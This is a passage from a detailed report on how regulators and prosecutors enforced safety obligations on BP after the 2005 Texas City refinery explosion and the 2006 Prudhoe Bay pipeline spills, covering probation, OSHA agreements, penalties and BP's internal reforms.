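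Rosenthal found this sampling acceptable. Under industry guidelines, a sample of 10 to 20 percent was adequate for most audits, and inspecting every piece of equipment would have taken years. Sampling is a reasonable way to learn whether a refinery has a working system for maintaining its relief valves, but it is much less useful for finding individual valves that are too small, because any outside the sample are not checked and stay in place.

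AcuTech's first report acknowledged that its audit did not include a detailed analysis of the eleven topics in the agreement. More than a year later, after a meeting with BP in August 2007, OSHA issued subpoenas, interviewed people, and learned that BP had not hired AcuTech to do the detailed work on pressure relief. AcuTech had examined how the refinery inspected and tested its relief valves, but not whether engineers had chosen the right valve for each piece of equipment. OSHA told BP that it had not fully complied, and demanded a report on BP's own work on relief valves, an independent expert to evaluate that work, and a timetable.

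On 16 January 2008, BP agreed to another audit after the government warned that noncompliance would threaten BP's plea bargain. So the criminal case led to some safety work before BP had entered its plea. But BP's offer was narrower than OSHA's demand. The new consultant would focus on two units that had once relied on blowdown stacks, and BP would extend any corrections to the rest of the refinery only if the consultant found major systemic problems. According to an OSHA timeline, the consultant reported in December 2008.

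AcuTech did no further checking of its own, and its later reports relied "solely on information provided directly to AcuTech by BP". The agreement allowed this because it required progress reports but not further inspections. According to Sawyer, BP also described some recommendations as "closed" once it had a plan for dealing with them, even if the work was years away.

AcuTech's final report, in February 2008, showed how much work remained. The refinery had 112 high-risk relief valves that discharged into the open air. BP had dealt with six and had projects under way for most of the others. BP had checked the risk of overfilling drums in three of 25 units. It planned to finish installing safety instrumented systems at the end of 2012, a year later than it had said in an earlier report and more than three years after the agreement expired.

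### How the agreement became a condition of probation

The plea agreement that BP Products signed in October 2007 provided for three years' probation. During that time the company had to comply with the OSHA agreement and with an order by the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, the state's environmental regulator, to reduce emissions from the refinery's flares. BP estimated that the OSHA agreement would cost $15 million and the Texas order $250 million. The law allowed up to five years' probation, but prosecutors told Rosenthal that they had chosen three so that BP would finish the work sooner.

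Probation began only when the judge accepted the plea on 12 March 2009. The OSHA agreement had six months left by then, but prosecutors and BP assured her that the plea would keep the agreement in force until probation ended.

This made the deadline even less clear. At a hearing in February 2008, a prosecutor had told Rosenthal that if she accepted the plea that day, BP would have to finish everything under the OSHA agreement by 4 February 2011, three years later. She didn't decide until March 2009, so by the same reasoning the deadline moved to March 2012. But OSHA kept treating September 2009 as the deadline.

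Probation gave the authorities a stronger threat. Before, if talks failed, OSHA could ask the appeals court to hold BP in contempt. Now prosecutors could also take BP back to Judge Rosenthal for violating its probation. They would only have to show that a violation was more likely than not, and a single violation could be enough for her to revoke probation.

### Why the judge did not require a monitor

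The victims did not trust OSHA to do the checking. They asked for an independent monitor with no loyalties to BP and for the parent company to guarantee the money for repairs. One of their lawyers told the court that government agencies were often understaffed and underfunded. The victims relied on Sawyer's report, which criticized the sampling, the missing work on relief valves and the slow installation of safety instrumented systems.

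Prosecutors replied in August 2008 that BP was complying, according to the Southeast Texas Record's *Prosecutors say BP is living up to safety standards*. OSHA certified that, based on what it knew at the time, it had found no evidence that BP was violating the agreement.

The plea agreement was binding, so Rosenthal could insist on a monitor only by rejecting the whole deal, and she decided that the lack of one did not justify that. Sawyer appeared to be right that AcuTech's audit had not met the requirement on pressure relief, but OSHA had found this itself and made BP order another audit, which Rosenthal took as a sign of diligence. OSHA met monthly with the refinery's managers, and prosecutors planned monthly talks with both regulators. Rosenthal also thought a monitor would create work that the court was poorly equipped to do, because a judge would have to assess the monitor's technical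 findings and settle disputes with BP.

Rosenthal's decision also rested on prosecutors' promise to return to court and seek "a revocation of probation or extension of probation" if OSHA found BP out of compliance during probation. She noted that she could then impose a monitor after all.

The evidence of compliance was weaker than it appeared. OSHA's certificate covered only what OSHA knew, and the agency did not begin its comprehensive monitoring inspection until 4 May 2009, less than eight weeks after the ruling. The inspection led to notices about pressure relief and safety instrumented systems, both of which Sawyer had raised. Rosenthal had understood OSHA to consider 2012 a reasonable date for finishing the safety instrumented systems and had found no basis for rejecting that view, but by October OSHA was penalizing BP for not having finished them.

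Whether a monitor would have made much difference is less clear. An engineer who inspected equipment in person could have found the gaps earlier, but OSHA found them within months, and getting BP to close them took longer. In hindsight, the concern about burdening the court looks overstated, because in 2010 BP agreed to pay for independent experts who reported to OSHA, with no need for a judge to resolve their technical disagreements.

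### The 270 notices and BP's reply

OSHA had told the Justice Department by July 2009 that BP was in breach, according to a department lawyer's letters quoted in *DOJ Refuses to Revoke BP's Probation Over Safety Violations*, from the news site Truthout. On 3 August Mark Briggs, who ran OSHA's Houston South office, wrote to the refinery manager, Keith Casey, about problems with relief valves and instruments. He added that BP had identified many uncontrolled hazards. He warned that if BP did not correct the problems by 23 September, OSHA would consider it in breach of the agreement, failing to abate the hazards, or both. Claims Journal (2009) reported that Reuters had seen the letter.

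On 21 September, the day before the agreement expired, BP formally asked for more time. OSHA refused on 15 October and issued the 270 failure-to-abate notices two weeks later.

OSHA's *Notice of Failure to Abate Alleged Violation* (2009) shows that all 270 notices came from two unfulfilled obligations. In 28 notices, each covering different units, OSHA cited BP for not properly auditing pressure relief. The other 242 concerned a single AcuTech recommendation, that BP adopt an industry standard for safety instrumented systems "as soon as possible". OSHA counted these by piece of equipment. For two items in one of the refinery's coker units, for example, BP had recorded a remaining risk of fire, explosion or toxic release, but had either not chosen a safeguard or not installed it. The 29 notices that OSHA later withdrew as duplicates were all among the 242.

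In a press release, BP (2012) said that it had completed about 660 repairs and recommendations by the deadline, and that its request for more time concerned only five. Its account differs from OSHA's largely because BP counted each recommendation once, while OSHA counted every unit or piece of equipment where it found the work unfinished. By BP's count, more than 99 percent of the work was finished, but the remaining work was meant to prevent overfilling and excess pressure, the dangers that had combined in 2005.

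Casey said BP continued to believe it was "in full compliance with the settlement agreement", and complained that OSHA had acted before the review commission could consider the dispute, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA fines BP $87.4 million in Texas City aftermath*. He also called the refinery's process safety work among the most strenuous the industry had seen, as Claims Journal's *BP Refinery in Texas Hit with Record $87 Million Fine* (2009) reports. Brent Coon, a lawyer for several victims, had already dismissed BP's claim of compliance as "lip service" in ABC13's *BP asks for more time to make plant improvements*.

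BP had a reasonable case on safety instrumented systems. The agreement gave no completion date, AcuTech had asked only that BP work quickly, and BP had openly reported that installation would last until 2012. Its case on pressure relief was weaker, because the agreement named the topic and OSHA had told BP in 2007 that the work was missing. Even so, OSHA had accepted BP's offer of a narrower audit and then certified that BP was complying. The review commission never decided who was right, because the two sides settled about a week before the hearing.

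### The second agreement

In January 2010 the Justice Department warned BP that it might seek to revoke or extend the probation if the company did not resolve the dispute to OSHA's satisfaction. The department did not go to court, citing "the interest of judicial economy". The warning still stood on 20 April, when BP's well in the Gulf blew out. By then BP Products had been on probation for 13 months, and prosecutors had known of the alleged breach for about nine months.

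The victims' lawyers pressed harder after the blowout. In a letter on 2 July, David Perry asked prosecutors to revoke the probation at once and prosecute BP for the original crime. On 12 August BP signed a new agreement with OSHA and agreed to pay the whole remaining $50.6 million penalty. The table compares the repair terms in OSHA's *Stipulation and Agreement* (2010) with those of 2005.

| | 2005 agreement | 2010 agreement |
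|---|---|---|
| Money for repairs | No set amount | $500 million, and more if needed |
| Deadlines for studies | Six months for the first audit report | Detailed schedules for the process units |
| Deadlines for repairs | None stated | Dates for some systems; BP to schedule the rest by February 2012 |
| Outside checks | One inspection, then reports based on BP's data | Quarterly reports by independent experts, with access to the site |
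| Refinery manager's pay | Not covered | Partly dependent on meeting the terms and deadlines |
| Expiry | 22 September 2009 | 12 March 2012 |

The independent experts would check a random 10 percent of BP's completed pressure-relief studies to see whether the studies were sound and whether BP had made the repairs it reported. They would also check every case in which BP had found one of the most serious hazards. BP nominated and paid the experts, but OSHA could object to a nominee, and the experts' reports went to OSHA, the union and BP at the same time.

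The 2010 agreement also dealt with the danger that remained while BP planned permanent repairs. Engineers used "credits" to measure how much more protection a hazard needed. Each credit meant a tenfold reduction in the probability of an accident or a comparable reduction in the harm, so three credits meant a thousandfold reduction. For hazards that needed three or more credits, BP had to start temporary measures within 72 hours. Within 90 days, those measures had to reduce the protection still needed to two credits or fewer. If BP could not do this, it had to shut the process down, unless OSHA accepted another plan.

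OSHA gave up some enforcement powers in return. If BP missed the final deadlines for correcting relief valves or installing many of the safety instrumented systems, OSHA could cite it for breaking the ordinary safety rules but could not issue failure-to-abate notices, which carry daily penalties. OSHA also had to go through negotiation and mediation before asking a court to enforce the agreement, and could not terminate it before March 2011.

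Jordan Barab, OSHA's deputy director, told Truthout that BP would not fool the agency again and that by settling, BP had admitted breaking the 2005 agreement. BP expressly denied this in the settlement. Perry thought the new agreement was full of loopholes, with exceptions to every deadline and no firm way to enforce them. He was largely right about the permanent repairs, but he overlooked the shutdown rule, under which a refinery could lose production, not just face another fine. OSHA could also still issue failure-to-abate notices if BP did not finish the required studies.

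### Why prosecutors did not seek revocation

On 8 September 2010 Daniel Dooher, a senior lawyer in the Justice Department's environmental crimes section, wrote to Rosenthal that the department was not seeking to revoke or extend BP's probation "at this time", and two days later he sent a second letter clarifying some points. According to Truthout, Dooher gave the new agreement with OSHA as the reason and noted that BP had to meet all the requirements of the 2005 agreement by 12 March 2012, the day probation ended. He said the terms of the new agreement were now conditions of probation too, and BP agreed.

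The victims' lawyers had met Dooher two weeks earlier. Coon told him that BP's $50 million payment only strengthened the case that it had broken the OSHA agreement, and therefore the plea agreement. Perry said there was "absolutely no accountability". David Senko, a construction manager who had supervised 11 of the workers killed in 2005, said the decision made him sick.

Truthout also objected to Dooher's deadline. Rosenthal's judgment required BP to "comply fully" with the OSHA agreement and mentioned extra time only for the Texas regulator's order. But a prosecutor had given the same deadline, the end of probation, in February 2008, more than a year before Rosenthal accepted the plea. That earlier statement would have helped BP if prosecutors had tried to prove a violation in court.

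A Justice Department official who spoke anonymously to Truthout blamed pressure from the top to settle corporate cases quickly. This is one person's view, and the official is not reported to have worked on the BP case. Revoking BP's probation would also have exposed the company to further prosecution, according to a Houston Chronicle report cited by the trade magazine ISHN, so prosecutors were giving up a serious threat.

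They could have taken the milder step of asking Rosenthal to extend the probation to the five-year maximum, until March 2014. The extra time would have been useful. OSHA's *BP Settlement Agreement Fact Sheet* explains that many of the installation dates would fall after March 2012. BP could safely install much of the equipment only when it shut units down for scheduled maintenance. Dooher could still tell the court that BP would meet its 2005 obligations on time, because the new agreement treated many of the later repairs as ordinary legal duties. Court supervision would therefore end before much of the equipment was in place.

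The refinery also released toxic chemicals for 40 days in 2010, and the Texas regulator accused BP of breaking emissions reporting rules and the terms of its probation. BP settled with Texas in late 2011, according to ProPublica. The Justice Department never asked the court to extend or revoke the probation.

### What BP had repaired when probation ended

BP's probation ended on 12 March 2012. A Justice Department spokesman told ProPublica that BP had met its obligations, including those covered by the 270 notices. More than 400 of the willful violations from 2009 were still unresolved, but the department considered them unrelated to the 2005 agreement and not serious enough to be crimes.

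The public could not check how much work BP had done. OSHA told ProPublica that it could not provide BP's quarterly progress reports or specify how many violations BP had dealt with. BP would not say whether it had made any of the improvements listed in the 2010 agreement. In July, four months after probation ended, OSHA announced that its inspections confirmed BP had corrected all the failure-to-abate violations as the 2010 agreement required. Because of how the agreement defined that work, some permanent repairs may still have been unfinished.

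Still, BP had made the refinery safer in important ways. By February 2008 it had cut the number of blowdown stacks in service from twelve to one. The remaining stack handled emergency releases of heavy oil, steam and condensate, and AcuTech reported that the risk was low. The other eleven were no longer connected to working processes, and nine of them had been demolished or belonged to mothballed units. BP had also evacuated or removed all trailers within 500 feet of blowdown stacks and flares, and moved about 190 people from trailers into other buildings. BP says it spent more than $1 billion on safety and infrastructure at the refinery between 2005 and 2009. The Department of Labor acknowledged BP's improvements even when announcing penalties.

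BP had other reasons for this work besides the penalties. It started the project to remove the stacks in late March 2005, within days of the explosion, and had also moved the trailers by the time it signed an agreement with OSHA six months later. The detailed checks of relief valves are a better test of what enforcement achieved, because BP promised them in 2005 but did not commit to a full schedule until 2010, after OSHA had inspected the refinery and proposed a record penalty.

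BP had also announced in 2011 that it would sell the refinery, and in March 2012 it expected to complete a sale by the end of the year. The 2010 agreement would have bound a buyer to its repair terms only if the sale took place before the agreement expired.

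## The Prudhoe Bay pipeline leaks and their penalties

BP's Alaska subsidiary, BPXA, was also on probation while OSHA and BP argued over relief valves in Texas. It had pleaded guilty in November 2007 to negligently spilling oil from a corroded pipeline at Prudhoe Bay. After another pipeline burst, the authorities in this case did ask a judge to revoke probation, but they lost.

### How the pipes failed

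The pipes that leaked in 2006 were oil transit lines, which carried crude from the field's processing plants toward the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. Prudhoe Bay was long past its peak production, and oil moved through the wide pipes slowly enough for sediment and water to settle. Investigators cut out a piece of the line that failed in March and found about six inches of sediment at the bottom of the 34-inch pipe. Bacteria thrived in the sediment, which shielded them from the flowing oil and BP's anti-corrosion chemicals. The acid they produced ate pits into the steel and eventually a hole, as the Department of Justice explained when it announced the plea deal.

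BP suspected that its own chemical treatment had made this worse, according to PHMSA's *Amendment No.1 to Corrective Action Order* (2006). BP added corrosion inhibitor at the production stage, but for a long time it had added none at the plant that fed the failed section. Under this theory, the lower level of inhibitor made the water in the pipe less toxic to bacteria.

Operators normally prevent such corrosion with "pigs", devices that travel through a pipeline. A cleaning pig would have removed the sediment and stagnant water. A smart pig, which carries instruments, would have revealed the corrosion at both places that later leaked. BPXA had not done this work for eight years. The Fairbanks Daily News-Miner (2006) reported that PHMSA's acting head told Congress most companies clean such lines every week or two, a claim BP disputed. A federal prosecutor said the industry norm ranged from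 quarterly to once every five years. BPXA's eight-year gap was longer than any of these intervals. On the eastern side of the field, BPXA's predecessor had stopped cleaning the transit line in 1992, after debris clogged strainers at the Trans-Alaska Pipeline.

The sediment also made the leak harder to notice, because BPXA's detection system needed a clean pipe to work well. Oil escaped for about five days before an employee smelled it on 2 March 2006. The spill, the largest ever on the North Slope, covered more than two acres of tundra and spread onto a frozen lake. JURIST's *BP subsidiary pleads guilty to Clean Water Act violation in Alaska* (2007) gives a volume of 134,000 to 267,000 gallons. PHMSA used 201,000 gallons in 2006, and the government's 2011 settlement used 5,054 barrels, or about 212,000 gallons.

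### What BP knew

BP employees had been warning about maintenance at Prudhoe Bay for years. In January 2001 a group of them wrote to Chuck Hamel, an oil industry watchdog, saying that BP was neglecting preventive maintenance and that they feared a major catastrophe. Truthout's *How Bush’s DOJ Killed a Criminal Probe Into BP* reports that in 2005 Hamel told Scott West, a senior EPA criminal investigator, that a section of pipeline at a caribou crossing was full of sludge and would eventually fail. The March leak later occurred at that crossing.

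While BPXA was on its earlier probation, for the waste dumping at Endicott, workers complained to the probation office, and BPXA's probation officer ordered the company to investigate. In October 2004 the law firm Vinson & Elkins reported to BP that a manager had harassed employees who raised safety and environmental concerns about the pipeline. It found no evidence for a separate claim that BP had falsified corrosion data. BP began changing its organization and budgets in 2005. Aunnie Steward, the lead prosecutor on the spill, thought these changes came too late, and that employees were by then so used to cost-cutting that they assumed nobody would fund their proposals. Court supervision had uncovered the harassment more than a year before the spill, but it had not led anyone to clean the pipe.

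BP replied that it had planned to pig the line in the summer of 2006 and that everyone had thought these lines unlikely to leak. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm BP hired, found that corrosion staff had made "tradeoffs" to meet budget targets. But according to *Savings undercut pipeline upkeep*, by the Alaska journalist Wesley Loy (2007), the firm also found that BP lacked a good process for assessing corrosion risk and that larger budgets alone would not have prevented the leaks. If BP misjudged which pipes were in danger, it could easily have spent extra money on the wrong ones. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), reviewed the firm's findings for Congress. According to the CSB, she saw "strong echoes" of Texas City in nearly all of the root causes, including pressure from budgets and production targets.

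### The corrective order and the August shutdown

The federal government did not regulate the transit lines before the spill, according to West, but PHMSA could intervene once it found a pipeline hazardous. On 15 March 2006, it issued a corrective action order. PHMSA's *Statement from the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration* (2006) explains that BP could not restart the failed line until it had inspected the line internally and externally and repaired every defect. BP also had three months to run smart pigs through the transit lines.

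BP missed the deadline, largely because it had gone so long without cleaning the lines. Pigs would have pushed years of sludge toward the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, whose operator warned that the solids could disrupt it. BP had no large facilities for catching the solids first. In May BP estimated that the sediment was 9 to 12 inches deep in parts of the eastern line. A month later it said that it had misread the scans and that the average was an inch or less. On 20 July PHMSA found that BP had not tried every available way to comply. It ordered BP to design permanent equipment for handling the solids and to plan how to drain about 17,000 barrels of oil from the failed section, which might still be corroding.

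Inspections that PHMSA had ordered revealed unexpectedly severe corrosion on the eastern side of the field, where about 1,000 gallons leaked in August. On 6 August BP announced that it would shut down the field, which analysts first expected to cut US oil supplies by about 2.6 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *BP Alaska North Slope Pipeline Shutdowns* (2007). BP eventually stopped production only on the eastern side, where it could not guarantee that the line was fit for service. It later spent about $200 million replacing the transit lines that had leaked, ten times what it paid in the criminal case.

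### The 2007 plea

On 29 November 2007 BPXA pleaded guilty to one misdemeanor under the Clean Water Act, and Judge Ralph Beistline sentenced it the same day. BPXA had to pay $20 million: a $12 million fine, $4 million for the National Fish and Wildlife Foundation to spend on the Arctic environment, and $4 million in restitution to the state. Prosecutors did not charge BPXA over the August leak because the company had responded quickly and cooperated with them. Beistline urged the company to place a high priority on maintenance "and maybe a little less priority on profits", according to Water Technology's *British Petroleum Exploration (Alaska) pleads guilty to violation of Clean Water Act* (2007).

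This was the subsidiary's second environmental conviction in eight years. The fine was 24 times as large as the first, but the charge was a misdemeanor instead of a felony, and the probation was three years instead of five.

The Department of Justice's *Prosecution of Environmental Crimes by the Environment and Natural Resources Division* (2007) lists three benchmarks that BPXA could meet to end its three-year probation after one year. It had to make significant progress in replacing lines like those that leaked, put a plan for managing the condition of its pipelines into effect, and get better at detecting leaks. These benchmarks dealt directly with the causes of the March spill. BPXA did not earn an early end to its probation, according to a court filing by its probation officer quoted in Truthout's *BP's Probation Officer Petitions Federal Judge to Revoke Company's Probation*. The only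 consequence of missing the benchmarks was that BPXA had to serve the rest of the three years.

### The dispute over closing the investigation

West had wanted to charge BPXA with a felony and to prosecute senior executives. Under the Clean Water Act a negligent spill is a misdemeanor, while a felony requires proof that the defendant acted knowingly. In an email of 12 June 2007, Steward suggested that prosecutors might prove this by combining what different employees knew and attributing it to BP. The company's corrosion engineers said they would have cleaned the pipe immediately if they had known how much sediment was in it, and other parts of the company did know about sediment in the line.

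On 28 August prosecutors and investigators met in Anchorage. By West's account, prosecutors asked what he could charge then, and he said only the misdemeanor. He asked for another year, then six months, then three, and they refused each time. BP had handed over 62 million pages of documents, and West still had a lot of evidence to review. He told Corporate Crime Reporter (*Wall Street Journal Editors Put Brakes on BP Story*, 2008) that prosecutors wanted to avoid the expense of a long trial, and that BP wanted to settle the Alaska, Texas City and propane cases together by October.

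West also claimed that Karen Loeffler, a senior prosecutor in Alaska, had privately told him that the order to settle came from Ronald Tenpas, a Justice Department official in Washington. Loeffler denied this. Tenpas said he agreed with the decision but had not made it.

West made his complaint public in 2008, after retiring, through the advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER). PEER's *Official Responses* (2008) contains the government's answer. The Justice Department said that career prosecutors had considered the case fully investigated and that the EPA and FBI investigators had agreed with their approach. The EPA said that more work was unlikely to be fruitful and that the plea left prosecutors free to charge individuals. The Justice Department office that investigates attorney misconduct later concluded that the prosecutors had acted appropriately.

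West admitted that he could not yet prove a felony, so the disagreement is about what he would have found with more time. The misconduct review does not settle that question, because prosecutors can act properly and still stop too early. Steward's email shows that West was not the only one who thought a felony charge was possible, but also that in June the prosecution still lacked firm proof that BP had acted knowingly.

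The criticism of the fine has more support. An EPA lawyer had calculated that BPXA could owe between $58 million and $672 million for the two leaks, according to PEER (2008). Even the low figure was nearly five times the fine. Nelson Cohen, the US Attorney in Alaska, worked with a range of $20 million to $35 million, based on a fatal 1999 pipeline explosion in Washington state. West, who attended the negotiations, said that Cohen opened with $20 million and BP soon accepted. Cohen called the amount a "judgment call". The EPA estimates relied on the same twice-the-gain-or-loss rule as the Texas City fine and varied more than elevenfold with the economic assumptions. Prosecutors therefore had reason to avoid defending one in court, but this does not explain why they opened at the bottom of their own range.

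### The civil cases

In March 2009 the Justice Department sued BPXA over the spills, its spill-prevention plans, its removal of asbestos from the pipelines, and its delays in obeying PHMSA's order. The two sides settled in May 2011 for $25 million, of which $20.05 million went to a federal oil spill fund. That is about $3,950 per barrel spilled, close to the 2010 maximum of $4,300 for gross negligence. EPA's *BP North Slope Clean Water Act Settlement* (2011) confirms that the government based the penalty for the spills on gross negligence, though it had charged only ordinary negligence in the criminal case. Of the $25 million, $4.5 million was for violations of pipeline safety law, according to PHMSA's *Enforcement Action Details*. PHMSA did not close the case until March 2012, six years after its first order.

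The settlement also required BPXA to set up an integrity program for 1,600 miles of pipeline, at an estimated cost of $60 million over three years. The *Consent Decree* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska required BPXA to collect records on each pipe, including past inspections, repairs, leaks and any known or suspected sediment, and use them to assess its risks. BPXA had to add new inspection results within 180 days and hire an independent contractor to monitor its compliance. These terms addressed the weakness Booz Allen Hamilton had found in 2007, but they took effect more than a year after the Gulf blowout. BPXA did not admit liability in the decree, although it had admitted negligence in its 2007 plea.

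The largest payment went to the state of Alaska, which owned the land and was entitled to 12.5 percent of production, and so had lost royalties while the field produced less oil. BP argued that output had quickly rebounded, so the state had lost nothing. In October 2012 three arbitrators rejected this argument and awarded the state $245 million. They found that it had lost royalties on about 30.3 million barrels, which the field would not make up until the end of its life. BPXA agreed to pay another $10 million to settle civil assessments for the spills, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *BP to Pay State $255 Million for 2006 Pipeline Spills and Shutdowns* (2012).

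Other companies owned parts of the field, and BP put its share of the judgment at about $66 million, Loy (2012) reported in *BP Alaska to pay $255M*. That was still more than the $45 million from the federal criminal and civil cases combined. The arbitrators were compensating a landowner for lost income, so the amount depended on how much oil BP had failed to produce, not on how badly it had behaved.

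### The Lisburne rupture

On 29 November 2009, two years to the day after BPXA's sentencing, one of its operators found a burst pipe near the Lisburne Production Center, next to Prudhoe Bay. The 18-inch pipe carried oil, water and gas from wells to the plant. The Associated Press' *Federal Judge Ends BP's Probation For Alaska Spill* (2011) misdates the spill to 2010. The Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation's *Situation Report* (2009), written ten days after the discovery, gives the correct date and a preliminary estimate of 45,828 gallons of oily material. Later reports of about 13,000 gallons count only the oil.

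A 24-inch pipe ran between the same two points. When the flow in the smaller pipe slowed or stopped in late May, operators did not notice because the larger one kept delivering all the oil they expected. Low-temperature alarms went off for 165 days, but BP had set them to "informational", which meant workers did not need to respond. The water left in the pipe froze, and trapped gas built up pressure. BP discovered the blockage on 14 November and was still deciding what to do when the pipe burst.

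BPXA's probation was due to end in late November 2010. On 17 November its probation officer, Mary Frances Barnes, asked the court to revoke it. Loy's *BP Alaska accused of probation violation* reports that Barnes argued BP had been criminally negligent in ignoring the alarms and the lessons of an earlier accident. In 2001 ice had burst similar paired pipelines on the North Slope, and BP had drawn up measures to prevent a recurrence. BP acknowledged in its investigation of the Lisburne rupture that it had not carried them out.

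BPXA faced up to five more years of probation and a $12 million fine. The court planned a hearing for April 2011, but prosecutors asked to delay it until September. The Clean Water Act applied only if the oil had reached a "water of the United States", and prosecutors needed more evidence that it had. BP argued that the wetland where the oil landed did not qualify. The hearing finally began on 29 November 2011, two years after the rupture was discovered, and lasted seven days.

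Prosecutors called BPXA a "recidivist offender". They planned to call its former compliance officer, Phil Dziubinski, as a witness. He had written to prosecutors in April 2010 that tight budgets had left too little money for maintenance at Lisburne, and he had compared the plant to Texas City. BP's lawyers replied that the government was relying on hindsight.

### Why the judge ended BPXA's probation

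On 27 December 2011 Beistline ruled that prosecutors had not proved criminal negligence. He dismissed the petition and released BPXA from probation. The table, based on Loy's *Judge rules BP didn't violate probation*, compares the main arguments with his findings.

| Issue | Prosecutors' argument | Beistline's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | Operators ignored signs that the flow had slowed or stopped | Operators did not associate the alarms with a blockage, a mistake but a reasonable one by the industry's standards in 2009 |
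| Flow monitor | BP should have had some way to detect a blockage | Industry standards did not require one |
| Training | Operators lacked proper training | The BP employees who testified appeared well qualified |
| Wider pattern | The spill showed that BP had not fixed its management problems | BP followed accepted industry practice and could not reasonably have expected the rupture |

Prosecutors had to prove that BPXA had committed a new offense, but they did not have to bring a new charge, and the standard of proof was as low as it would have been in the Texas City case. Both of the offenses they alleged required negligence, so proving that BPXA had another spill or a poor safety record was not enough.

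The government also had to show what a careful operator would have done differently, and BP had most of the expertise. BP was the biggest operator on the North Slope, and its engineers could explain how they ran the line. The government's expert had never visited the Lisburne plant or worked with similar facilities, and Beistline did not find his evidence on industry standards credible. When few companies run a technology, a regulator may struggle to find an independent expert who can say what normal practice is, or whether it is good enough.

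The 2001 rupture was the prosecutors' best evidence. Beistline concluded that BP could not reasonably have expected a similar accident, which is hard to reconcile with that rupture unless the earlier pipelines were too different to serve as a useful warning. BP called the Lisburne rupture unprecedented for a pipeline of its type. Beistline also noted BP's finding that neither corrosion nor poor maintenance had caused the Lisburne rupture, which made it harder to treat as a repeat of the 2006 leaks.

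The judge did not think the government had been wrong to bring the case, and he warned BP that it now knew such a line could freeze and burst. He said he would "view the entire matter differently" if it happened again in similar circumstances (Loy, 2011, *BP wins, government loses in probation case*). The ruling therefore made it easier to prove negligence if another line froze and burst, but it would help little if BP's next accident had an unfamiliar cause.

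More specific probation conditions could have avoided much of this argument. If the court had ordered BPXA to carry out the safety recommendations from its own accident investigations, prosecutors could have relied on BP's admission that it had not done so after 2001, without having to prove what caused the rupture or that BP should have foreseen it. The Texas City probation did include specific repair obligations, but in that case the Justice Department chose not to go to court.

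Barnes told Truthout in 2010 that she would let the criminal and civil investigations of the rupture proceed first. Nobody had yet asked Beistline to act on the Lisburne spill when the Gulf well blew out that April, almost five months later.

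## What BP reformed after 2005 and whether it reached Gulf drilling

The 2007 guilty pleas did not bind BP's Gulf drilling subsidiary, so penalties on the refinery and pipeline businesses could affect drilling mainly through the parent company in London. Its directors and executives would have to see the accidents as a sign of a wider problem and write new rules for the whole group. Managers in the Gulf would then have to apply those rules to their wells and include them in contracts with rig owners. BP wrote new rules, but its Gulf drillers had barely started using them when the Deepwater Horizon's well blew out.

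### The Baker panel

The best-known outside review of BP's safety came from a panel that BP set up and paid for. On 17 August 2005 the Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent study of its safety culture and how it oversaw safety at its North American refineries. BP agreed the same day. In October it announced a panel of 11, chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The members included a union official who monitored refinery safety, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, and Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies the safety of complex systems.

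The report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) covers only BP's five US refineries. Under the panel's charter, members had to keep to those refineries and could not assign blame for past events. They visited the refineries, surveyed the workforce, interviewed managers and sent in technical consultants. BP's Alaska pipelines leaked while the panel was at work, but both pipelines and offshore drilling were outside its remit.

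The panel found that BP had become much better at preventing personal injuries and had wrongly taken this as evidence that process safety was acceptable too. Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls, so they are a poor measure of the risk of a rare explosion. All five refineries had tolerated serious departures from safe practice. BP gave plant managers wide discretion without making clear what it expected of them on process safety. It also combined the refineries' safety data before passing it to the top executives in the refining business, so they could not tell from it which refinery was in trouble.

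The panel was more cautious than the Chemical Safety Board, which blamed cost-cutting two months later. It thought BP had not always provided enough resources for process safety, but could not tell whether BP had ever deliberately withheld them to save money. It was more direct about the chief executive, John Browne, saying the refineries would probably have been safer if he had led on process safety as he had on environmental issues (MarketWatch, 2007).

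Some of the panel's ten recommendations were for the parent company. The panel wanted BP's directors to set goals for process safety and hire an independent monitor to report to them every year for at least five years. But the recommendations on management systems, audits and safety indicators concerned refineries, so BP could follow them without changing how it drilled wells. The panel also urged other companies in refining, chemicals and similar industries to apply its findings.

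### What BP announced and what it did

Tony Hayward replaced Browne in May 2007. Browne left earlier than planned because he had given untrue evidence in a court case about his private life, so the change was not simply a response to the accidents. In 2006, BP America had appointed Stanley Sporkin, a retired federal judge, as ombudsman so that employees could raise safety concerns without going through their managers. An ombudsman can investigate hazards that workers notice and report, but finding the ones they miss still requires a systematic search.

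When the panel reported, BP said it had already taken a number of steps in line with the recommendations and would plan more, according to Processing Magazine's *BP Acts on Advice of Safety Review Panel* (2007). The largest spending it could point to was a 25-month, $1 billion renewal of the Texas City refinery, the site of the explosion, which BP America (2007) described in a press release on the day of the plea deals. The company also said it was working to strengthen and standardize process safety "at all BP-operated facilities", but gave no budget or deadline for this wider effort.

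The main tool for the wider effort was the Operating Management System, or OMS, a set of rules for running every BP business. It replaced an older program called Getting Health, Safety, and Environment Right. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the third volume of the agency's report on the Gulf blowout, describes OMS as more rigorous than its predecessor. Each business had to keep a register of its risks, update it every year, and compare its operations with the company's standards at least once a year. Engineers had to study what could go wrong and check whether the safeguards were adequate.

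BP developed its Operating Management System (OMS) in response to the investigations of the Texas City explosion. It announced the system in 2006, before either the Baker panel or the Chemical Safety Board published its final report, and none of the penalties required it. The link between the sanctions and OMS is therefore loose. Fines and prosecutions may have added to the pressure on BP, but so did the deaths, civil settlements and bad publicity.

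BP also changed how it informed its directors about safety. It hired Duane Wilson, a retired refining executive and member of the Baker panel, to advise them for five years. It expanded the role of the board committee responsible for safety, set up an executive committee on operational risk, and began producing a quarterly safety data report called the Orange Book.

In March 2007 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called for BP to appoint a new director with expertise in process safety, but BP did not follow this recommendation as written. By April 2010 no independent director had a background in refinery operations and process safety, and no independent member of the safety committee had professional experience of offshore drilling. Wilson could advise on refineries, but the directors still depended heavily on BP's managers to point out what was missing from the drilling data.

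### How far the new system had reached by April 2010

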